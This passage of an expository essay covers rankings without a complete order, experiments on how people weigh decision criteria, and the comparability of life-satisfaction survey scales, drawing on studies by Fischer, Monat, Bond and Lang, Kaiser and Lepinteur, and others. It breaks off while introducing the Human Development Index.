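Suppose Taylor's essay isn't as good as Kyle's. It seems to follow that Kyle's is better. But if the essays could not be ranked, Taylor's would not be as good as Kyle's, but Kyle's would not be better either, so the inference would be invalid. Dorr and colleagues argue that the best explanation of why the inference seems valid is that there are no cases where two things cannot be ranked.

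Their other main argument begins with the inference that if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, Kara is healthier than Sam. By the same reasoning, a good career is better than one that isn't good. In a series of musical careers whose salaries rise in steps of $10, from a career that isn't good to one that is, there must be a point where a career that isn't good is followed by one that is. If small improvements usually fail to settle comparisons, some legal career should be unranked against both of these neighbours. But if the legal career is good, it is better than the lower neighbour, and if it isn't good, it is worse than the upper one, so it is ranked against one of them either way.

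A believer in incomparability could say that no such legal career exists at that point in the series. But the same argument applies to "very good" and "extremely good", so there would have to be many unexplained exceptions like this one.

Dorr and colleagues also explain why people say that neither of two comedians is funnier and that they are not equally funny. They suggest that "not" here means "not definitely", as it does when people say that a man with borderline hair loss is not bald but not *not* bald either. Nobody takes that remark about baldness as a refutation of logic.

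Chang had already argued that the two kinds of case differ. She says we can settle a borderline case of baldness by arbitrary choice, but after we have listed the acceptable ways of comparing two careers, a real question remains about which is right. Dorr and colleagues reply that whether a career is good can be just as puzzling, even though "good" is plainly vague.

Another reply, which Johan Gustafsson gives, is to reject the inference that a good career must be better than one that is not good. Suppose a career counts as good if it scores at least 5 at every admissible weight. The inference could then fail. A career with scores of (5, 5) is good, since its total is always 5, while A is not good, because it scores only 4 at the lowest weight. But (5, 5) is not better than A, because A scores 6 at the highest weight. The inference is safe only if "not good" means scoring below 5 at every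 weight.

This is a consistent position, but ordinary speakers draw the inference without checking which meaning applies. On the vagueness view they don't need to check, because the inference holds at each weight taken separately. The linguistic evidence therefore somewhat supports vagueness over incomparability. It is less decisive than Dorr and colleagues suggest, since people's use of "better" may reflect the ordinary cases in which comparisons are easy. Dorr and colleagues also assume that every statement, even a vague one, is either true or not true, but this assumption is false on some theories of vagueness. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive further controversial conclusions from Comparability and acknowledge that opponents may treat these as reasons to reject it.

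Universal comparability would not necessarily give an analyst exact weights. If it is true that one of two careers is at least as good as the other, but indeterminate which one, the analyst still has a range of weights and no reason to choose 0.47 over 0.53.

### Choosing without a complete ranking

A person who can't rank two options still has to choose. Amartya Sen distinguishes optimising, choosing something at least as good as every alternative, from maximising, choosing something that no alternative beats. If the only two options can't be ranked, neither is optimal, but both are maximal. Chang thinks maximising is too weak a standard, because a justified choice needs a positive relation between the options. In her view, choosing either option is justified if they are on a par, but not if they are incomparable.

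Maximising one choice at a time can also leave a person worse off. Someone with A = (10, 0) may exchange it for B, and later exchange B for (9, 0). Neither exchange is for something worse, but the person ends up with less income than at the start and no more fulfilment. A simple remedy is never to accept an option worse than one already given up. Broome similarly says that a person may change their mind and reject an earlier choice, but that endorsing both choices at once is puzzling.

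Caspar Hare's puzzle about risk separates the explanations more sharply. Let B+ = (0, 11), and suppose that a coin toss decides the outcome of two gambles:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B+ |
| Y | B | A |

Hare thinks we should choose X because it gives an even chance of the two improved careers, while Y gives an even chance of the two original ones. He thinks this even though the outcome of X is unranked against the outcome of Y whichever way the coin lands, which seems to leave no reason to prefer X.

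His conclusion holds for every weight in the set. If income has weight w, the expected score of X is ½ × 11w + ½ × 11(1 − w) = 5.5, and the expected score of Y is 5. Anyone who thinks there is a correct but unknown weight, or that it is vague which weight is correct, should therefore choose X. Someone who thinks the careers are truly incomparable can reject this conclusion by holding that one gamble is better than another only if its outcome would be better on at least one side of the coin.

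## Experiments on how people weigh criteria

Analysts regularly ask people how much weight they give to criteria such as income and artistic fulfilment, then treat the answers as a correct exchange rate, whether or not one exists. Experimenters can check whether the weights behave like an exchange rate. They usually change the list of options, which gives people no reason to change their preferences, and see whether the weights change as a conversion between units would require.

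### Changing the range

Suppose a buyer compares cars that cost between £10,000 and £20,000, and gives price and comfort a weight of 0.5 each. The cars above £15,000 are then withdrawn, but comfort still varies as much as before. If every pound matters equally to the buyer, the difference between the lowest and highest price now matters half as much, so the weight on price should fall to a third and the weight on comfort should rise to two thirds.

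Fischer tested this rule in two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). Direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. Swing weights and trade-off weights did, but by less than the rule requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber had already found the same shortfall in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993). The shortfall was larger when people stated ratios between weights directly than when the experimenters used regression to infer the weights from people's judgements of whole options.

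Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects these results using an index devised by von Nitzsch and Weber. The index is the change people make in the odds of a weight, w/(1 − w), divided by the change they should have made. It is 1 for perfect adjustment and 0 for no adjustment. The last column of the table shows what each published score would mean for the car buyer, whose weight on price should fall from 0.50 to 0.33.

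| Experiment and method | Index | Buyer's new weight on price |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer, direct importance | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Fischer, swing weights | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Fischer, trade-off weights | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.41 to 0.38 |
| Von Nitzsch and Weber, average | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The error in a weight of 0.48 is larger than it looks, because the weight now applies to a range of £5,000 instead of £10,000. The buyer seems to value each pound almost twice as highly as before, just because the list no longer includes some expensive cars.

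Errors of this size can change a decision. In one of Monat's examples, a buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price, and the three cars on the shortlist cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Because the prices are so close, the weight on price should fall to 0.18. The $16,100 car, which is the best on everything else, should then win easily. A buyer who adjusts as well as Fischer's swing weighters did would still give price a weight of 0.51, and the $15,900 car would beat the $16,100 car by 5.07 to 4.94 only because it is $200 cheaper.

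### The ranges people may have in mind

People who ignore the range may be answering a different question from the one the analyst intended. In *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, Shanteau (1980) compared how rival schools of researchers defined a weight. One school asked people, for example, how important cost is in choosing a car, and put the answers into a weighted sum. Keeney and Raiffa, who wrote the standard text on trade-offs, used almost the same formula but warned that its constants "do not indicate the relative importance of the attributes".

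Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, ran two early experiments and found that people's weights hardly changed when the range of the options did. They suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when a few options are added or removed. For example, someone asked how important cost is may think of the usual prices of cars. If so, the weights could convert scores correctly over that range, and the analyst's mistake would be to multiply them by scores based on a different range.

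Six experiments by Beattie and Baron (1991), which Monat describes, give this idea some support. In five of them, people did not adjust their weights to the range. In the sixth, people judged scores for leadership and interpersonal skills on made-up scales that they could not relate to anything familiar, and they adjusted their weights substantially. With no range of their own to rely on, they apparently used the one they were given. But Yeung and Soman (2005) found that people respond more to the range when a criterion is easier to evaluate, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

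### Fixed global scales

Monat proposes keeping the importance weights and changing how options are scored. The analyst asks the buyer to name a terrible price and an excellent one from their own knowledge of cars. These prices score 0 and 10, instead of the worst and best on the list. A buyer who names $20,000 and $12,000 would score the three cars at 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 for price. A difference of $200 then stays small whatever else is on the list, and nobody has to revise the weights when a car is added.

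To test the proposal, Monat asked 42 students and staff at an American university to compare three cars priced at $22,900, $23,000 and $23,100. With global scales and importance weights, everyone's scores ranked the $23,000 car above the $22,900 one. With swing weights and scales that ran from the worst car on the list to the best, 6 of the 42 got the opposite order. Monat counts these six results as errors because the $23,000 car was better on fuel economy and style and equal on performance.

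Some of the six may have preferred to save $100, since the better car offered only one more mile per gallon and one more point out of ten for style. The global method could hardly have detected this preference, because $100 was worth less than a tenth of a point on the average scale people chose. Price would have needed about 13 times the weight of style to put the cheaper car ahead.

But Monat's figures suggest that these people overlooked the range. Among those for whom the two methods disagreed, the median weight on price was 0.36 for the global range of $10,000 and 0.33 for the $200 range on the list. The price range was fifty times smaller on the list, while the ranges of the other criteria were only three to five times smaller, so the weight on price should have been much lower.

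Global scales solve the problem of a changing list, but they don't provide the exchange rate between criteria. The worst price people named ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. Suppose two buyers agree that $18,000 is excellent and give price the same weight, but one calls $31,000 terrible and the other $60,000. A saving of $1,000 then counts more than three times as much for the first buyer, even if they care equally about money, because the end points also affect how much each dollar counts.

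The natural remedy is swing weighting on a fixed range, which asks how much the move from the terrible price to the excellent one is worth compared with a similar move on another criterion. Monat advises against it, arguing that it would account for the range twice. That objection seems wrong, because a weight has to express the value of going from 0 to 10 on whatever scale the analyst uses. Importance weights do that only if the range the buyer has in mind matches the end points the buyer names, and Monat admits that nobody has confirmed that it does. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others, although Monat replies that they never asked people for their global extremes.

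### Asking the same person in five ways

If a weight converts units, every sound way of asking for it should give the same answer. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, tested this on 407 people over the internet, most of them students. Each person named three jobs they might realistically take, chose between two and five criteria, and scored the jobs. They then gave weights by five methods in random order:

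- Direct weighting, using any numbers they liked.
- SMART, which gives 10 points to the least important improvement and more to the others.
- Swing weighting, which starts from the most important improvement instead, at 100 points.
- Trade-off weighting.
- The Analytic Hierarchy Process, which asks how many times more important one criterion is than another, on a scale from 1 to 9.

All five methods put the same job first for 69 per cent of people and gave the same complete ranking for 56 per cent. Earlier studies had found less agreement, but agreement was fairly easy to reach in this one. Each person scored the jobs only once, so the methods could differ only in the weights, and a job that scores best on every criterion comes first whatever the weights are. Even so, almost a third of people would have received different advice about which job to take depending on the method used.

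Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, traces much of the disagreement to how people choose numbers. A person weighting four criteria by SMART might start at 10 and go up to 20, 40 and 70. In swing weighting, the same person might start at 100 and go down to 90, 80 and 70. Both sets rank the criteria in the same order, but the most important criterion has seven times the weight of the least important under SMART and only 1.4 times under swing weighting. Pöyhönen concludes that people use the numbers mainly to rank the criteria, while the weighted sum uses them as ratios.

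An experiment with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which attaches phrases to its numbers, gave similar evidence. Some people saw a version in which "strongly more important" stood for 2.33 instead of 5. They chose the phrase nearly as often, in 18 per cent of comparisons, compared with 22 per cent when it stood for 5. If people had been reporting a ratio, cutting the number by more than half should have made a larger difference.

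People don't have to state ratios of importance in trade-off weighting, which is one reason it did best in Fischer's experiments. But he also found that it gave more weight to the most important criterion than the other methods did. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, show that the weights it produces depend on which criterion the analyst measures the others against. They asked 336 people about flats that differed in rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. Rent mattered most to most people.

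One version of the procedure measures against the most important criterion, here the rent. People state how far the rent would have to fall from €1,500 to be as good as cutting the commute from 15 kilometres to 5. If they start from €1,500 and stop too soon, they understate the value of the shorter commute. The other version measures against the least important criterion, the distance to the shops. People state how much shorter the commute would have to be to match a move from 500 to 100 metres from the shops. If they stop too soon, they overstate the value of the commute, because a small part of its range appears to match the full improvement in distance to the shops.

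| Average weight | Most important criterion as rod | Least important criterion as rod |
|---|---|---|
| Most important criterion | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Middle criterion | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Least important criterion | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The averages shifted modestly in the direction Sun and colleagues predicted, but one person's weight on the middle criterion differed by 0.66 between the two versions. If people's trade-offs had been consistent, both versions would have given the same weights, because the exchange rate between rent and shops would equal the rate between rent and commuting multiplied by the rate between commuting and shops.

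Sun and colleagues recommend asking both sets of questions and finding the weights that best fit all the answers. In their experiment, these weights were about 0.58, 0.30 and 0.12. Using both sets should cancel some of the bias if the two errors are about equally large. But a compromise will tend to lie between the two sets of answers wherever the true weights are, so the result is only weak evidence that the new weights are more accurate.

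### Splitting one criterion into several

A conversion rate should also stay the same however finely the analyst divides the criteria. If comfort consists of good seats and low noise, the weights on seats and noise should add up to the weight on comfort. In experiments since the 1980s, people have usually given the parts of a criterion more total weight than they gave the undivided criterion.

Pöyhönen reports that a group weighted two broad criteria, A and B, and gave B an average weight of 0.53. When A was split into two parts and B into four, B's parts received a total weight of 0.64. Equal weights on all six parts would have given B 0.67, so the group came close to weighting the parts equally.

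Using numbers as ranks can produce this effect. Suppose a buyer gives price 100 points and comfort 90, so comfort has a weight of 0.47. When comfort is split into seats and noise, the buyer gives price 100, seats 90 and noise 80. Comfort now has 170 of the 270 points, or 0.63, although the order of the answers looks reasonable. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers the related explanation that people start with equal weights and then adjust too little. It uses this assumption to build a model that estimates the bias and corrects for it.

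Group averages can exaggerate how regular the effect is. One person in the group was almost perfectly consistent, giving B a weight of 0.77 as a whole and 0.79 in parts. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averaging across many people pulls weights towards equality, so an average can show a bias that an individual does not have. In a later experiment, Pöyhönen looked at individuals and found that splitting a criterion lowered its weight for some and raised it for others. An analyst therefore can't correct one person's weights by subtracting the average bias.

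### Choices that change with the list

All these experiments rely on people's ability to put numbers on their preferences. Asking people to choose between options avoids this. If someone has a fixed rate of exchange between pay and effort, adding other options shouldn't change which of two jobs they prefer.

Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, tested this with 1,603 people, who ranked four work contracts and might have to carry one out. Two contracts were the same for everyone. One paid £2.20 for counting symbols in 9 images, and the other paid £2.70 for 12. The other two contracts widened either the range of pay, to £0.10–£4.80, or the range of work, to 1–20 images.

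Widening the ranges made no detectable difference to people's choices between the simple contracts. When the range of work was wide, 48.1 per cent of people preferred the less demanding job, compared with 47.3 per cent when the range of pay was wide. Bondi and colleagues then added two tasks to every contract, translating numbers into letters and waiting, and the shares became 43.4 and 30.5 per cent. With more to think about, people gave extra weight to pay when its range was wide. Time pressure had a similar effect on choices between the simple contracts, where the shares were 59.1 and 49.6 per cent.

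The 12.9-point gap in the complicated version is a minimum estimate of the share of people who would switch, because each person saw only one list and switches in opposite directions cancel out. For the same reason, the result for simple contracts doesn't prove that everyone had a stable rate of exchange. An earlier experiment with a similar design, by Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2021), found an effect of about 10 points in the opposite direction. Somerville (2022) also found an effect in that direction, with participants willing to pay about 17 per cent more for a product when a seemingly irrelevant option widened the range of prices. Bondi and colleagues suggest that a wide range makes a fixed difference look small in simple choices and attracts attention in complicated ones. Their own results support only the claim about complicated choices.

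The best known example of a choice that depends on the list of options is the subscription offer for *The Economist*. Dan Ariely offered web for $59 or print and web together for $125, then added print alone for $125. Nobody chose print alone, but web's share fell from 68 to 16 per cent and the bundle's rose from 32 to 84. Klimenko repeated the experiment with a class of 60 students, half of whom saw each list. Without the print-only option, 85 per cent chose web and 15 per cent chose both. With it, 35 per cent chose web, 62 per cent chose both and one student (3 per cent) chose print alone. The groups were small, but a 50-point fall in web's share is unlikely to be due to chance.

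The general pattern, called the attraction effect, has appeared in many other experiments. Rath and Marupudi report in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect* a consensus that the effect is robust when the options are described by numbers.

Ariely regards the change as irrational, since an option that nobody wants shouldn't affect the choice between the others. Klimenko thinks it is reasonable, because few readers know what a subscription is worth and so they learn from the prices on offer. If print alone costs as much as print and web together, they can infer that print is a high-quality product and the web edition is free. A buyer who ignored such clues would often overpay. Klimenko accepts that sellers can exploit this by raising the price of print from $80 to $130 just to make the bundle look good, and suggests that buyers protect themselves by weighting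 each option by its market share.

This is a good defence of the buyers, but it weakens Klimenko's further claim that no set of absolute utilities can explain what they did. If the print-only price changes what people believe about the product, new information has raised their utility for the bundle. Each list can then have its own absolute utilities, as a house can have one value before a survey and another afterwards. In a better test of his claim, experimenters would tell buyers that a coin toss had set the price of the print-only option. If the option still made the bundle more popular, information from the price could not be the reason.

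### A common currency in the brain

Some neuroscientists have looked for a common scale in brain activity instead of asking people for weights. In 2012 Levy and Glimcher argued from brain-imaging studies that activity in one part of the frontal cortex tracks the value of different rewards, such as food and money, and so serves as a common currency. Hayden and Niv objected in 2021 that such activity need not represent value, because a brain can learn what to choose without calculating what each option is worth.

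Mullett (2014) found no brain region that encoded the absolute financial value of a reward. In related experiments on choices with several criteria, the weight people gave to a level depended more on its rank among the levels they had seen than on its size. A signal based on rank could guide a choice between the available options, but it would change with the list of options, which an absolute utility cannot do. Even a signal that rose with both a car's comfort and its safety would show only how someone was trading them off at that moment. It would be a common unit only if it implied the same trade-off rate the next day, with different cars.

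### Faulty questions or no scale

Most of the failures in stated weights seem to come from how the weights are measured. Stated weights vary with the wording of the question and the number it starts from. Answers to trade-off questions, which mention definite amounts, come closest to following the range rule. A person with a perfectly stable rate of exchange between criteria could still write down weights of 70, 80, 90 and 100 out of habit.

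The work contracts are harder to explain this way, because nobody had to state a weight. In the complicated version, at least one person in eight seems not to have used the same rate between pay and effort for both lists. They may have had a rate they would have endorsed with more time, since they were probably overlooking some of the tasks. Or they may have formed a preference only when asked for one, based on whatever stood out.

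One way to tell these apart is to show people their inconsistent answers and let them reconsider. Sun and colleagues left this step out of their experiment, although it is part of their full method. Pöyhönen tried something similar in small groups and found that weighting biases shrank as people learned how the method worked. If someone's answers settle on the same weight however the analyst asks, the earlier disagreement was probably error. If the answers remain inconsistent after the person has understood the conflict, the analyst has no basis for choosing one weight and should check whether the same option ranks first across the whole range of answers.

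## Surveys that compare satisfaction between people

In surveys, large numbers of people rate how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers average the answers, compare groups, and estimate how much income would make up for losing a job. If a step on the scale represents the same amount of satisfaction for everybody, the answers provide the unit that Robbins thought economists could not get from evidence.

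### What a 7 out of 10 would have to mean

The economist Andrew Oswald uses the term "reporting function" for the way a person turns a feeling into a number. The table shows how reporting functions can differ, using assumed true satisfaction levels of 4, 6 and 8. Nobody can observe true levels directly.

| How people report | True level 4 | True level 6 | True level 8 | What their answers can compare |
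|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports the true level | 4 | 6 | 8 | Levels and gains |
| Ben adds 1 to every answer | 5 | 7 | 9 | Gains |
| Ben squeezes his answers towards 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Neither |
| Everyone uses the same unevenly spaced scale | 4 | 7 | 8 | Levels |

Ben's extra point shifts his whole scale. This cancels out when he reports a change, so unit comparability holds but level comparability does not. Squeezing or stretching the scale changes the size of his unit, and when it is squeezed, a real gain of 2 looks like a gain of 1. In the last row, a 7 means the same thing for Ann and Ben, but two equal improvements appear as gains of 3 and 1.

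Researchers who follow the same people over time often subtract each person's average answer. This removes a constant shift in a person's answers, but it doesn't correct for stretching, uneven spacing or a shift that changes from year to year.

### Reversing an average by relabelling the answers

The General Social Survey asks Americans whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. These answers have an order, but the question doesn't define how far apart they are. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that ranking two groups by average happiness therefore depends on an assumption the data cannot support.

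Suppose two groups answer as follows, and a researcher codes the answers first as 0, 1 and 2, then as 0, 1.5 and 2.

| Group | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average, first coding | Average, second coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| B | 5% | 80% | 15% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Both codings keep the answers in order, but they rank the groups differently. Group A has more people at each extreme. Giving "pretty happy" a higher score widens the gap between it and the bottom answer, which favours Group B because fewer of its people chose the bottom answer. B ranks above A when the score for "pretty happy" is more than five eighths of the way from the bottom answer to the top.

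No relabelling can reverse a comparison if one group does better at every cut-off. For example, group A might be 10 per cent not too happy, 40 per cent pretty happy and 50 per cent very happy, and group B 20, 50 and 30 per cent. A then has a larger share above the first cut-off (90 per cent against 80) and above the second (50 against 30), so it has the higher average under any relabelling that keeps the order of the answers. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) extends this condition to regressions that adjust for other variables. An estimated effect keeps its sign under every such relabelling if and only if it has the same sign at every cut-off.

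Bond and Lang set a stricter condition, because people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. With three possible answers, we can rank group A above group B without further assumptions only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. Without the first two requirements, people in A who gave the lowest answer might be unhappy enough to pull A's average below B's, or people in B who gave the highest might be happy enough to raise B's average above A's. The third ensures that A's average is no lower than B's even if everyone in A is as unhappy as their answer allows and everyone in B is as happy as theirs allows. Real surveys hardly ever meet these conditions.

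Many researchers assume instead that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. This settles the ranking only if both curves are equally wide. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, while B has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1.2. Replacing each person's happiness h with e^(ch), for a positive constant c, keeps everybody in the same order, and a group's average becomes

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2),

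where μ and σ² are its original mean and variance. When c is 1, the exponent is 1.5 for both groups. For any larger c, B has the higher average. The distributions at that point are less skewed than incomes in the United States, which Bond and Lang use as a reference.

In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) apply this method to nine well-known findings and reverse them all. One is the Easterlin paradox, that happiness has not risen as countries have grown richer. On the bell-curve assumption, average happiness in the United States fell slightly as national income rose, and the spread of happiness also fell. Stretching the unhappy end of the scale, with a c of about 0.68, is enough to remove the fall in the average. For happiness to rise with income by a statistically significant amount, at the 5 per cent level, c must reach 2.25.

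These reversals show that the order of the answers alone can't establish the findings. They are weaker evidence that the findings are wrong, because skewed incomes give little reason to think happiness is skewed too. A researcher can also compare medians, whose order no relabelling can change. But the median person is "pretty happy" in both A and B, so the medians don't show which is happier, and adding up people's satisfaction requires averages.

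### How uneven the steps are

Relabelling matters less if people space the answers almost evenly. In a new version of *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) measure how uneven the spacing is by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers by its largest possible value. The score is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap covers the whole scale. With three answers, the score is the difference between the two gaps divided by their sum, so the order of groups A and B reverses only if the score is above 0.25.

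In April 2026, researchers asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The participants then used sliders, which started in random positions, to place the eleven answers along a line so that the distances matched how they had understood the scale. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average score was 0.17, and very few scored above 0.5. About 36 per cent said they had meant the steps to be equal.

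Other methods mostly gave scores between 0.12 and 0.17. In one, the researchers told a random subset of respondents to treat the scale as evenly spaced and compared their answers with everyone else's. In another, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call these departures from even spacing mild, which is a little generous, because sliders set at random would score about 0.3 on average. But the departures differed from person to person and were largely unrelated to personal characteristics, so they should partly cancel when researchers average over a group.

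Kaiser and Lepinteur tested how such departures affect published research by reproducing 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. About 60 per cent of the estimates change sign under at least one possible relabelling, but only about 25 per cent do so under a relabelling that scores 0.20 or less. Almost none of the main estimates that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level change sign under a relabelling that scores that low.

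The relative sizes of effects are much less secure. In an illustration using 1.2 million answers to Gallup surveys in the United States, treating the steps between answers as equal implies that someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. Relabellings that score up to 0.20 give figures from $186,000 to $312,000. Survey answers can therefore be good evidence that unemployment lowers satisfaction but poor evidence of how much money would offset it. An absolute utility requires evidence of relative size, because a weight is a rate of exchange between criteria.

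Kaiser and Lepinteur also asked whether grouping answers into categories hides large differences between people who give the same answer. When people rated their satisfaction on both an ordinal scale and a continuous one, the estimated effects were nearly identical. This makes Bond and Lang's stricter condition less worrying in practice, although both scales had a lowest point, which limited how much misery people could report.

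Some people use only a few of the scale's numbers. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this. As a result, researchers have underestimated how much income adds to satisfaction, and education has sometimes seemed to add nothing or to reduce it.

### Testing for shifts and stretches

The relabelling results assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Bond and Lang tested this on surveys that offered at least four answers. Four answers have three boundaries between them. Bond and Lang used two to fix each group's zero and unit, then checked whether the third fell in the same place for every group. It never did, assuming that happiness followed a bell curve or one of the skewed versions of it. But the test cannot detect whether a group shifted or stretched the whole scale evenly, because fixing the first two boundaries removes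 those differences.

To detect shifts and stretches, researchers need something that everybody should rate alike. In 2004 Gary King and colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whose situations respondents rate along with their own. If Ann rates a character 8 and Ben rates the same character 6, part of the gap between their ratings of their own lives may come from how they use the scale.

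*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) discusses two objections by the economist Angus Deaton and others. People may differ in how well they can imagine a stranger's situation, and they may fill in missing details from their own lives. Deaton also pointed out a testable prediction of the method, that someone whose life matches the character's should give both lives the same rating.

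Benjamin and colleagues added questions unrelated to well-being, which asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how dark a circle was, how curved a line was and how large a region was on an imaginary map. Nine of their 18 calibration questions were visual tasks like these, and the other nine were vignettes. In all, 5,970 American workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk completed the survey, and the main analysis covers the 3,358 who passed strict quality checks.

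People who rated the pictures higher tended to report higher well-being, with a correlation of 0.12. For ratings of the vignettes, the correlation was 0.39, but this may be partly because people projected their own lives onto the situations described.

Leaving out errors in individual answers, the model for a person's report r is

r = 60 + α + β(w − 60),

where w is the average rating that people would give to the same state, α is the person's shift and β is the stretch. The value 60 is an estimate of the point around which people stretch their answers. The standard deviation of α was about 8 points, and 95 per cent of people had a β between 0.4 and 1.6. Suppose neither Ann nor Ben has a shift, but Ann's β is 0.4 and Ben's is 1.6. If both improve from a state that people would on average rate 70 to one they would rate 80, Ann's answer rises from 64 to 68 and Ben's from 76 to 92. The same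 improvement looks four times as large for Ben.

Correcting for these habits hardly changed the estimated relationship between life satisfaction and characteristics such as income, age and marriage, but it changed several of the estimates for anxiety. The average life satisfaction rating was near 70, where different groups used the scale similarly, while the average anxiety rating was near 55, where they differed more. The correction also reduced the estimated variance of well-being by more than half, although about four fifths of that reduction came from allowing for random errors in people's answers.

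A check against physical measurements supports the method. Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their own height on a scale from 0 to 100 and to report it in feet and inches. With both measures standardised, a perfect match would give a coefficient of 1. The correction raised the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight.

It is less certain how far the correction extends to satisfaction. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that habits common to all kinds of question account for about three fifths of the differences in scale use, so pictures cannot reveal all of these differences. The method also translates everyone's answers onto the average respondent's scale, which may be unevenly spaced. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released two reviews in November 2025. Both praised the method, but Caspar Kaiser wanted more diverse and reliable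 samples, and Alberto Prati warned that even two extra questions can be a burden in a large survey.

Asking people to rate pictures also can't settle Jevons's question of whether one person feels everything more strongly than another. Suppose Ann feels everything more strongly than Ben, but each uses 100 for the best life they could have. They may then give their lives the same rating and the circle the same rating, so there is no difference between their ratings to correct. The correction makes their use of numbers comparable, but treating equal corrected ratings as equal amounts of satisfaction requires a further assumption.

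### Reported feelings and later actions

Researchers can also test the answers by checking whether they predict what people do. According to Kaiser and Lepinteur, Kaiser and Oswald found in 2022 that reported satisfaction with jobs, housing, health and other parts of life predicts later decisions to quit, and that the relationship is nearly a straight line. For example, if 20 per cent of people who rate their job 4 leave within a year, about 16 per cent of those who rate it 5 and 12 per cent of those who rate it 6 might leave.

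A pattern like this is good evidence that the answers are more than arbitrary labels. It also gives some support to the view that the steps on the scale are evenly spaced, but only if quitting falls in a straight line as actual satisfaction rises. Uneven steps would produce the same graph if the relationship between satisfaction and quitting curved in a way that offset them.

The pattern cannot show that Ann and Ben have equal units either, because Ann could feel everything more strongly than Ben and still report the same numbers and leave her job on the same day. A straight line for the population can also hide large differences between people. If each extra point of satisfaction lowered the chance of quitting by 8 percentage points for half the people and made no difference to the rest, the average chance would still fall by 4 percentage points with each extra point.

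### Building a measure from circumstances and preferences

*Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq 2021) mainly considers measures that do not depend on satisfaction scores. It describes a person's life by a bundle of attributes a, such as income, health and leisure, and the person's preferences R between such bundles. It calls the pair (a, R) a history, and a well-being measure assigns a number w(a, R) to each history.

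The construction follows two principles. Under the Same History Principle, two people with the same attributes and preferences are equally well off. The Deference Principle requires that w(a, R) be at least as high as w(b, R) exactly when a person with preferences R finds a at least as good as b.

The first principle makes some levels comparable between people, and can extend a comparison of one person's gains to another person's. Suppose a move to a drier flat would benefit Ann more than a pay rise would. If Ben has the same history as Ann both before and after the rise, then the move would benefit Ann more than the rise would benefit Ben.

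Adler and Decancq find the principle compelling, and it is reasonable for most policy decisions. But it rules out the possibility that Ann feels everything more intensely than Ben. An analyst who thinks this matters can add happiness to the list of attributes, but then has to find a way to compare Ann's happiness with Ben's.

Neither principle is enough to compare people whose preferences differ. One solution, which Adler and Decancq call the equivalence approach, converts each life into an equally good one in a common reference situation. Suppose Ann earns £30,000 a year, Ben earns £26,000 and both have a bad back. Ann would give up £10,000 of her yearly income to be healthy, while Ben would give up only £2,000 of his.

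| Reference situation | Income Ann would need | Income Ben would need | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect health | £20,000 | £24,000 | Ben |
| A bad back | £30,000 | £26,000 | Ann |

Both rows are consistent with each person's own preferences, but they differ on who is better off. Choosing perfect health as the reference is a value judgement, because Ann's and Ben's preferences do not require it, even though it may seem the more natural choice.

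The other main approach uses preferences between lotteries. These preferences determine a person's expected utilities except for the zero point and unit of the scale, as in Harsanyi's theorem, so the analyst still has to decide how to align the scales of people with different preferences.

Deferring to people's preferences is also a value judgement, which Adler and Decancq defend by appealing to autonomy. A planner who overrides Ann's ranking of her own possible lives replaces her view of what is good for her with the planner's. But they allow an analyst to "launder" preferences first, by correcting those that are inconsistent or rest on false information, and perhaps by removing sadistic ones. The analyst also has to choose which attributes to include, and Adler and Decancq acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous account of how detailed the list should be.

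## Scoring systems in public and professional use

Institutions that rank countries or weapons have to choose a list of attributes and a formula before theorists agree on either. Few publish how much of one attribute makes up for a loss in another, but anyone can work this out from the formula.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, education and income in one number for each country. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the method. UNDP first rescales each indicator to

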